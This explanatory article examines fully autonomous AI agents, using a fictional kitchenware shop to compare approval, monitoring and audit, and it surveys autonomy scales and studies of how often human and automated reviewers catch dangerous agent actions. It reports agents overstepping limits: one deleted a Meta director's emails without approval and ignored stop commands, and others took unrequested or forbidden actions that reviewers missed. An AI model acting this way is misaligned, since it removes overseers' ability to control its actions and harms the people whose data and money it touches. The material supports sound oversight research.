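# Full autonomy for AI agents: acting without human review, its risks and the case for it in low-stakes work

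## How an AI agent acts and where a person can check it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through software tools. It can send an email, edit a file or move money itself, whereas a chatbot only replies with text and the person who asked decides what to do with it. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that starts it and gives it its goal and permissions. Some operators check every action their agents take, while others check hardly any. Under full autonomy, which some scales of autonomy label level four, no person approves the agent's individual decisions or routinely reviews them afterwards. Whether anyone should run agents that way, and for what work, depends a good deal on what a reviewer could have prevented.

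The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement to the 1970s and notes that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. The underlying mechanism is much the same in both cases.

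### From a goal to an action

An agent runs in a loop. The operator writes a goal and some instructions in ordinary language, and a program passes them to the model along with a list of tools, which are functions the model can call by name. The model replies with a tool call, which names one tool and gives its inputs. The program runs that tool, adds the result to the earlier text, and passes everything back to the model, which then chooses the next call. This continues until the model replies with a final message instead of a call, or something stops the loop.

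The owner of an imaginary small online kitchenware shop has given an agent two jobs, ordering stock when it runs low and granting refunds. A customer writes that a £40 teapot arrived cracked. The agent calls one tool to open the email and another to look up the order, and finds that the parcel arrived six days ago. It opens the shop's returns policy, which allows refunds for damage within thirty days. It calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, reads the payment company's confirmation, and calls the email tool to tell the customer. The whole process takes five calls and perhaps half a minute. The model chose each step based on what the last one returned, without anyone having written a rule for cracked teapots.

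Agents' flexibility makes them hard to test. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before launch cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might take, because nobody can list them all, so somebody has to judge the actions while the agent is running.

Two of the shop agent's five calls matter more than the others because they changed something in the outside world, by moving £40 and by sending a customer a message. The other three only read something. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) makes the same distinction, sorting 177,436 publicly available agent tools into those that perceive or reason and those that act. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use. That estimate uses downloads as a proxy for use, so it shows what people equipped their agents to do rather than what the agents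 did.

The model only produces text, so whether a refund happens depends on the program around it, which *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls the harness. The harness runs or refuses each call and keeps the record. It works within permissions, which are rules about what the agent may use and to what extent, and it holds credentials, the passwords and digital keys that outside services use to recognise a request as legitimate. The shop's agent needs a key from the payment company. If that key works for any order and any amount, the agent can refund any amount on any order, whatever the owner has told it. The model will usually follow an instruction never to refund more than £50, but a £50 limit set at the payment company holds even when the model doesn't follow the instruction. An agent's standing authority is the set of permissions, money and credentials it may use without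 asking each time.

A person chooses the ceiling, but that is not human review, which means a person examining the agent's individual decisions with the power to stop or reverse them. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers, most of them at one large company. The developers configured agents beforehand and planned the work jointly with them, and they also watched the agents run and reviewed the results. The preparation shapes what an agent will attempt, but it doesn't determine whether anyone checks the agent's individual decisions.

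### Approval, monitoring and audit

A person can check the teapot refund before the harness runs the call (approval), while the agent is working (monitoring), or after the money has been sent (audit).

Under approval, the harness holds the refund call until the owner approves a request showing the amount (£40), the order and the reason (item damaged). For an action that nobody can undo, this is the only human check that reliably comes in time. But the request may not show the owner enough to catch a mistake. If the agent has confused two orders from the same customer, the request will look like a correct one, and the owner will discover the mistake only by opening the email and the order, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save. Approval also delays refunds, so a customer who writes at eleven at night waits until morning. An owner who answers forty such requests a day, nearly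 all harmless, may start approving them without reading, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue.

Under monitoring, the agent issues refunds on its own while the owner follows a running list of its actions and can halt it. A single refund goes through before anyone could object, but the owner can notice a pattern, such as a third refund in ten minutes to the same address, or an agent that has begun refunding everybody who mentions a late parcel. If the owner stops the agent then, the shop loses three refunds rather than sixty. This works only if somebody is watching, understands what the list shows, and has a way to stop the agent within reach. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people can keep up, because agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them.

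The stop control can fail too. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a February 2026 incident involving Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on making AI systems behave as people intend. Yue had told an agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. It began deleting them anyway and continued when told to stop. Yue could not halt it by phone and had to run to the computer.

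Under audit, the owner reviews the week's refunds on Friday. By then the teapot money has gone and the customer has an email confirming it. The owner can still prevent next week's mistake by rewriting the policy, lowering the ceiling or taking the refund tool away. How much of this week's damage the owner can repair depends on whether the action was reversible, meaning that someone can fully undo its effects with little effort or expense after noticing it. An order for 300 unwanted teapots is reversible until the supplier ships them. Money refunded to a stranger's card is harder to recover, and the email can't be unsent. In Shi and DiFranzo's terms, a checkpoint that comes after a payment or a message records consent too late.

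An audit of the finished code can also miss what the agent did while writing it, such as deleting data or reading a secret file. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how they reviewed their agents' code and actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The survey recruited volunteers through social media and a paid research platform, so the exact share may not apply to developers in general.

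Anyone choosing an AI agent will find it easier to learn about its logs than about its checkpoints or means of recovery. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public research papers and technical or policy documents on agents. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 of them, the placement of checkpoints in 6, and means of recovery in 2. Companies may well have controls that they do not describe in public.

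In practice operators mix these checks. The shop's owner might approve every refund above £50, glance at the list of actions at lunchtime and read one refund in ten on Fridays. The refund for the £40 teapot then needs no approval, and although the owner may notice it in the list at lunchtime, there is only a one in ten chance of it being read on Friday. If the owner gives up both the approvals and the Friday reading, the agent is fully autonomous, even though its software hasn't changed. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people watch an agent more or less closely depending on the risk and complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and how rushed they are. One practitioner said that following an agent too closely turns its user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

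### How far practice has moved

The most detailed public figures on how agents act and where people check them come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so they describe only one company's customers. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from two sources. One is Claude Code, a coding agent, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. The other is the public interface that businesses use to build Claude into their own products, where Anthropic sees only isolated tool calls, of which it sampled 998,481. For privacy reasons, its researchers could not read the data themselves, so Claude classified each call, judging from context how risky it was and whether a person seemed to be involved.

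At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which removes all manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

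Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approval to monitoring. That is plausible, but an interruption is weak evidence that someone was monitoring the agent. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more steering.

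While the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The rise was smooth across new model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause and that people were also trusting agents more or giving them bigger tasks.

In the sample from other businesses' products, 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% of actions looked irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

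Irreversible actions are rare on average, at 0.8% of calls, or one in 125. But that average is weighted heavily toward software engineering, which accounts for nearly half the calls and where people can test work before releasing it. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and the shop's agent sends one with every refund.

Later measurements show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April. Each user instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. In the shop example, the owner would decide that damaged goods qualify for a refund, and the agent would decide which goods count as damaged. The report excludes non-interactive use,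 which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, so it omits the runs most likely to have nobody present.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point either bypassed them or told the program to stop asking about system commands. These measures differ from February's, so the numbers do not form a single trend. On 14 August the company replaced human approval with an automated reviewer as the default on its individual and team plans, so users there must now change a setting to get human approval back. The reviewer is a separate model or program that allows or blocks each call, and it hands decisions back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In late October Anthropic moved to extend the arrangement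 to most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Businesses may be hesitating more than individual users. Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports two surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% said they let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% said the same. Nineteen points is a large drop for one month, and a difference in who answered might explain part of it.

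On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents of this kind, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after the user closes the app, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. A profile page shows what the Dot is doing, what it is watching and what it has finished, and the user still approves every purchase. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user doesn't have to be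 involved until just before the request goes out. The shop may also use an agent to reply, with or without a person approving the response.

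## What level-four autonomy means

A Dot isn't fully autonomous when it shops, because its user approves every purchase. Whether it counts as a level-four agent depends on the scale. Researchers and companies have published several scales, which differ in what the levels measure and where each level begins.

### Where the levels come from

The numbering goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how a person could control a distant vehicle's arms and sensors while a computer did part of the job. Their scale had ten levels, from human control to full automation. It had a single dimension, so more control for the computer meant less for the person, and many later scales kept that assumption. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the numbering from that scale through the levels for self-driving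 cars to the recent ones for AI agents.

The phrase "level four" is familiar from driving, where SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sets out six levels, numbered zero to five. At level three, the driver must take over when the car signals. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a car that drives itself in slow, dense traffic on a divided highway and alerts the driver when the traffic clears or a snowstorm arrives. At level four, the car does all the driving within set conditions and handles the fallback itself if something goes wrong. Nobody expects the person inside to step in, according to FAME's *Level 4* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving. At level five, the car does all of this without being limited to set conditions.

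Some scales for AI agents keep this meaning, in which a level-four agent acts independently within a boundary. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, calls level four "full autonomy under constraints" and gives the example of a warehouse robot that manages stock inside a fenced site, where supervisors can override it. Mirsky's example of level five is a digital agronomist that runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest without human oversight.

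*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, which ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. With no stars, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. With one star the model chooses between paths, with two it picks a tool and the inputs, and with three it also decides which step comes next and whether to continue. A four-star system writes new code and runs it. The paper calls this kind of system fully autonomous and argues that nobody should develop it. The October 2025 version still labels the levels with stars instead of numbers, so "level four" is a reader's shorthand for four stars, which is the fifth level of five.

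*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates all five with the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level four the agent plans and researches alone, but it asks the user for a password when it meets a login page and for a yes or no on the report's format. At level five it delivers the report, and the user can only read the agent's logs or press an emergency off switch.

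Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil rate how much independence an organisation allows an agent in *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026). At A4, or "mind on", people set the goals and constraints in advance, approve no individual actions, and stay available for exceptions. At A5, or "mind off", people set policies and the agent makes and carries out all the decisions within them.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-level scale from 1990, so it has no level four. A system at the first level achieves objectives that people set, one at the second also adapts to changes in its surroundings, and one at the third develops its own objectives.

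If the kitchenware shop's owner stops approving or reading any of the agent's refunds and stock orders, the same agent moves to a different level on almost every scale.

| Scale | What the levels measure | Level four | Highest level | The shop's agent, with nobody reviewing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues (2025) | How much of the program the model controls | Four stars: the model writes and runs new code | The same | Three stars: it chooses among tools that someone else built |
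| Feng and colleagues | How little the user takes part | User as approver: clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Level five, user as observer: logs and an off switch | Level five, or level four if it still asks for passwords |
| Zheng and colleagues | How much independence the organisation permits | A4, "mind on": people set goals and limits but approve no actions | A5, "mind off": people set only policies | A4 |
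| Adewumi and colleagues | Who sets the objectives, and whether the system adapts | None | Level three: the system develops its own objectives | Level two |
| Driving (SAE International) | How much of the driving the car does, and in what conditions | All of it, within set conditions, with no user expected to intervene | Level five: all of it, in all conditions | Nearest to level four, since it handles only refunds and stock |

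Because of these differences, a ban on four-star systems would cover different products from a ban on unreviewed agents. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs fits the four-star description even if a programmer approves every command. (Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues specify code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", which narrows the class.) The shop's agent gets only three stars, although nobody checks anything it does.

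Newer schemes give level four other meanings. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an A3 agent acts alone within fixed limits, and an A4 agent can also hand some of its authority to other agents. According to Lassiter and Bent, a system at the top level of the OECD's four-level scale acts without any human involvement.

### Defining full autonomy by who reviews

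That last meaning is the closest to the definition most useful for deciding whether to give up human review. Under that definition, full autonomy depends only on whether a person approves or routinely reviews the agent's individual decisions. Someone who checks the agent's actions live is also reviewing them rather than approving them, since many will already have taken effect.

This definition has the advantage that an outsider can check whether an agent meets it. An inspector could ask the shop's owner who reads the refunds and when, then look for the approvals in the records. It would be much harder to establish whether the agent had developed its own objectives. The answer also doesn't change when a better model comes out. Zheng and colleagues avoided tying their levels to particular models or test scores for the same reason, since the levels would soon have become obsolete.

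The definition can also apply to one kind of action at a time. If the owner approves every refund above £50 and never looks at the smaller ones, the agent is fully autonomous for small refunds only, which a single label for the whole agent would not show. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns AI models that build and test software, likewise sets a maximum level for each class of action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places the right level for a class of tasks at the point where the expected harm and the cost of review balance.

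The definition covers very different agents. An agent that names holiday photos and one that trades shares are both fully autonomous if nobody reviews what they do. How much damage each could do depends on other factors, such as what it has access to and whether anyone can reverse its actions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the need for a person's approval as part of the oversight design and reversibility as a property of the action. For example, requiring approval for the shop's emails to customers would not make them any easier to recall once sent.

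Some researchers would also object that "fully" is too strong a word for an AI shop assistant that issues refunds. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is plausible if "fully autonomous" means performing every task without oversight or control, the top level of one scale they reproduce. An agent that issues small refunds without human review has far less autonomy than that.

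### What an agent can do and what it may do

What an agent can do without restrictions (its capability) is different from what its operator lets it do (its permission). Zheng and colleagues compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval first.

Capability has its own scale, from C1 to C5. A C3 agent can analyse a dataset when someone asks it to. A C4 agent given a broader goal, such as producing a market report, can find the data, plan the steps and carry them out. Reviewers first establish the capability level, which caps how much autonomy they may consider. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the permitted level if it isn't. If the risk is still too high at A1, where a person starts every task, the system needs a redesign before anyone uses it.

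The company applied this to two systems it had already deployed. One finds gaps in the data from drilling sensors, works out what caused them and runs jobs to fill them. It can do all of this from a single request, so it scores C4, but a badly run job could corrupt other data downstream. The company therefore holds it at A3, where a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. The other system helps oilfield engineers, who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It scores C3 and may only give advice (A2), because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. Zheng and colleagues present the cases as evidence that the method manages risk. The cases show that a company can give an agent less autonomy than its abilities would allow, but they don't compare results at two levels of autonomy, so they can't show how much harm the limits prevented.

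An agent can also have little capability and a great deal of autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day with only a calculator as a tool. They treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can change without changing the model or its tools.

Their proposed test doesn't quite fit that idea. An evaluator first runs the agent on tasks with no help. If it succeeds often enough, the evaluator rates it level five, and otherwise adds human involvement until it does. This measures how much help the agent needs, which is closer to capability than to autonomy. An operator may still choose to approve every action of an agent that passes alone, or never check what a poor agent does.

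*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* splits permission into whether an agent may take part in an action and how independently the action may proceed. The model behind the shop's agent could probably draft a lease or negotiate with a landlord, but the owner has not permitted either. The agent may refund customers, but the owner must still decide whether it may do so without review, and full autonomy concerns only that decision.

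### Goals, off switches and thermostats

An agent can be fully autonomous without having goals of its own. The shop's owner wants damaged goods refunded and the shelves stocked, and the agent works out how. It may set itself smaller aims, such as finding a cheaper supplier, but they all serve the owner's purpose. Adewumi and colleagues reserve the term "fully autonomous" for systems that develop their own objectives without responsible human oversight, and many of their worries concern systems that abandon the goals people gave them. An unreviewed agent could do that too, and people might take longer to notice. But it could also make expensive mistakes while pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

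The user can still stop an agent in this mode. Even at the highest level of autonomy that Feng and colleagues describe, the user keeps an emergency switch. The shop's owner can stop the refunds at any time by canceling the payment key. But an owner who never reads the refunds will probably see no reason to do so until a bank statement or a customer's complaint reveals a loss.

A thermostat also acts all winter without anyone reviewing its decisions. Adewumi and colleagues class it as a simple reflex agent, which follows rules of the form "if this, do that". The person who sets it to 19 degrees can predict what it will do at any temperature, so there is little left to review. Nobody can predict the shop's agent this way, because it has to interpret an angry email, a blurred photograph and a returns policy, and choose among many possible steps. Smart thermostats, which learn a household's habits,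 fall between the two, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* counts them as AI agents. But they control only the heating, and the people in the room soon notice when they get it wrong.

### What the mode requires in practice

An agent can be fully autonomous for half an hour if a programmer lets it change some files and never reviews the changes. To run part of a business that way for months, an agent also needs standing authority, a way to start work by itself, memory that lasts between days, a way to handle exceptions, and rules set in advance.

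Without standing authority, the shop's agent would have to ask for a password or a payment each time, and the owner would in effect be approving its actions again. So the owner gives it a payment key that can issue refunds up to £50, accounts with two suppliers, and £400 a week for stock. Without such limits, an agent that can make purchases from a bank account could drain it, as *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* warns.

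The agent also has to begin work without a request. The program around it can start it when an email arrives, when the stock of teapots falls below ten, or at seven every morning. The same paper gives the example of a system that monitors a refrigerator and buys whatever is running out, without the owner's knowledge. The agent is still doing something its owner wanted, but no person chooses when it acts, so no one is necessarily thinking about the purchase when it happens.

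A language model doesn't by itself remember earlier runs, so the program must save notes and supply them again. If the agent orders sixty teapots on Tuesday and they won't arrive until Friday, it will find the shelf still empty on Wednesday and may order more unless it has a record of the first order. According to Mirsky, effective agents need persistent memory and a persistent mission, meaning a lasting set of objectives that guides them from one task to the next. Memory can also preserve a mistake. If the agent wrongly notes that a supplier offers free returns, the error will affect every later order until someone corrects the note.

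Exceptions are cases the owner didn't plan for, such as a supplier discontinuing the teapot or a customer asking for a refund on day thirty-one because they were in hospital. At level five on Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent keeps trying solutions or changes its approach until it gets past the obstacle. At Zheng and colleagues' A4, people remain available to handle such cases. The shop's owner could tell the agent to refuse late refunds, allow them up to £20, or set them aside. If the owner decides the ones set aside, the agent is fully autonomous only for the rest. Owners who get many such referrals still have reviewing to do, though they may have concentrated it where it is most useful.

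Rules fixed in advance replace much of the owner's judgement. The returns policy, spending limits and list of suppliers all have to be right before the agent starts, because nobody will be there to interpret them. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at A4 to come more often from errors in design or specification than from errors in execution. Suppose the returns policy allows refunds "within thirty days" but doesn't specify whether that means thirty days from order or from delivery. An owner reading individual requests would notice the gap the first time it mattered, but the agent may settle on one reading and apply it to everyone.

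### Three hard cases

Suppose a second model checks every refund the agent proposes and blocks the suspicious ones, much as Claude Code's auto mode does with a coding agent's actions. No person looks at the refunds the second model allows, so the agent is fully autonomous for those. If the second model sends a doubtful refund to the owner, the owner's decision counts as human review.

Some published schemes would treat this case differently. Feng and colleagues count either a person or another AI as a "user", so an agent that needs a second model's approval might sit at level four on their scale with no human involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists AI-assisted oversight as a part of human oversight, alongside approval checkpoints, monitoring and batch review. But it also requires human decisions at defined points, which an automated reviewer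 that never consults a person doesn't provide. Leaving machines out of the definition isn't a judgment of how well they review. An automated reviewer may catch more bad refunds than a tired owner would, and using separate terms for human and automated review makes it easier to compare them.

The second case is a business whose owners let an agent run everything and step in only when a decision is illegal or unethical, as at some experimental shops run by AI. Whether the agent is fully autonomous depends on how the owners find out about such decisions. If they read the agent's orders, prices and messages to look for them, they are reviewing its individual decisions, so it isn't fully autonomous, even if they rarely object. If they read nothing and wait for a complaint or for the agent to raise the matter, it is fully autonomous except in the cases that reach them. Two businesses with the same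 stated policy could therefore be running in different modes. A record of how often the owners stepped in wouldn't show which mode a business was in, because few interventions could mean that the agent behaved well or that nobody was reading.

In the third case the shop's owner reads only a weekly summary. A typical one might report 42 refunds worth £1,310, three stock orders and no complaints. The owner can use it to check on the business, but can't tell from the totals whether a refund went to the wrong customer. If the agent writes the summary, it will also leave out any mistakes it didn't notice. The agent is therefore fully autonomous. The summary falls far short of the standard that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sets for the stricter case where a person approves each action. Under that standard, the person must see the evidence, where it came from and how uncertain it is, and must form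 a view before seeing the machine's recommendation. The paper adds that an operator who cannot meet these conditions should not count as oversight.

A summary that lists each refund with the customer's email and the reason counts as batch review if the owner reads it and can still correct mistakes. Reading a sample can be enough. No exact percentage separates a routine review from a token one, but the odds of catching a repeated mistake give some guidance. If the agent makes the same mistake in twenty refunds, an owner who reads one refund in ten, chosen at random, has an 88% chance of seeing at least one of them. The chance falls to 2% if the owner reads one in a thousand, and the owner will then probably learn of the mistake from a customer.

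## How much human review catches

An owner who reads one refund in ten will probably come across a repeated mistake, but still has to notice that something is wrong. Researchers can measure how often people notice by mixing bad actions in with good ones and calculating the share of bad ones that reviewers stop, called the detection rate. In recent studies of people supervising AI agents, this rate runs from about 5% to about 60%. Much of the spread seems to come from what the reviewers saw and how often they were asked to review.

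### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Before making its automated reviewer the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared it with human approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ever ran.)

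The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and the testers refused 6 that it would have allowed.

The testers also did worse as they saw more prompts. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue can explain the decline, but not why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Unless the timing of each tester's dangerous prompt was random, some of the decline may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, because those who click quickly get there sooner.

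In an earlier version of the automated reviewer described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent could read files and make edits inside the project without a check. Most other actions went to a separate model, which received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent couldn't persuade it to approve something. The model first gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to lean toward blocking, and then reasoned at length only about the calls it had flagged. The second step cut the share of harmless calls blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission.

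Anthropic's records of ordinary use fit the experiment, though they are weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click by reflex. But if nearly every prompt is harmless, an attentive user would approve nearly every one too. The contrast with plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may reject a plan just because they want the job done differently, not because it is dangerous, but people who reject that many are evidently reading them.

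The company also looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how common such harm is overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice on high-stakes changes will do their riskiest work under manual approval. That could produce a gap like this even if both checks worked equally well.

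### How far the comparison reaches

The experiment compared people with a machine check, so it supports replacing human review with that check for this kind of command. It doesn't support removing both, because people still stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands.

The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. A programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than people usually are. All of them were judging computer commands, and a shop owner judging refunds might do better or worse. Anthropic makes the product and was about to change its default, so it had an interest in the result.

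Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of coding agents, responded the day after Anthropic published. He agreed that people tire of confirming actions and that the automated reviewer is better than asking them constantly. But 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and he wanted more independent confirmation, above all of Anthropic's claim to have stopped prompt injection (instructions hidden in material an agent reads, meant to make it serve someone else). He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

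Later independent evidence suggests that the 89% is specific to commands that are obviously dangerous. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated reviewers of three coding agents on requests that left something unsaid. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without mentioning that it may delete only the user's own files. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves. Across such tasks, Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of 24 actions (54%) that went beyond what the user was entitled to request, and the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 (93%). Using a stronger model did not reliably improve the results.

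The reviewers had little chance of recognizing most of the 143 forbidden actions in the study, because for 132 of them the rule against the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating whose files the agent could touch and where, the three reviewers approved between 8% and 26% of the forbidden actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones.

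A person approving those deletions would have had an advantage over the machine, because people generally know what they meant, but they may not use that knowledge. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

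That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, for several plausible reasons. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each of which described the action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount. More than a third of the actions deserved a refusal, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single bad command. The remaining 40% also weren't all ordinary mistakes. Of the participants asked to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 21% allowed a public post saying they were away.

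### Deferring to the machine

A tired reviewer stops reading, but even one who reads carefully can still accept what the machine suggests, a tendency known as automation bias. Aviation researchers first described it in people who followed automated advice and disregarded evidence against it. It can appear even in short sessions.

Wrong suggestions from an AI can mislead even experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 20% of the time, compared with 80% when it was right. Very experienced radiologists did better,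 but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

AI errors can still mislead reviewers who have been trained to look critically at AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included such training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given recommendations with planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, than doctors given unaltered ones. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

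Programmers reviewing an agent's code show the same pattern. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests didn't reveal. The instructions had warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked the code.

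Noticing a failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a task with an obvious error came immediately before one with a hidden error, participants caught the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came between the two, they caught it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the result is worrying for human approval of agents' actions, because a good agent does long runs of correct work between mistakes.

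A human reviewer could make a good system worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone but did worse than the better of the two. The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%, and together they managed 69%. In another, on classifying bird photographs, the AI again scored 73% but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

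The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after getting advice from an algorithm. Approving an agent's actions can work differently. If an automated reviewer and a person must both approve an action before it runs, the person can block more actions but can't overrule the machine's blocks. In Anthropic's experiment, this would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. Letting people overrule the machine's blocks is riskier, and the meta-analysis suggests that they would often judge badly when to do so.

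### When a check is worth its cost

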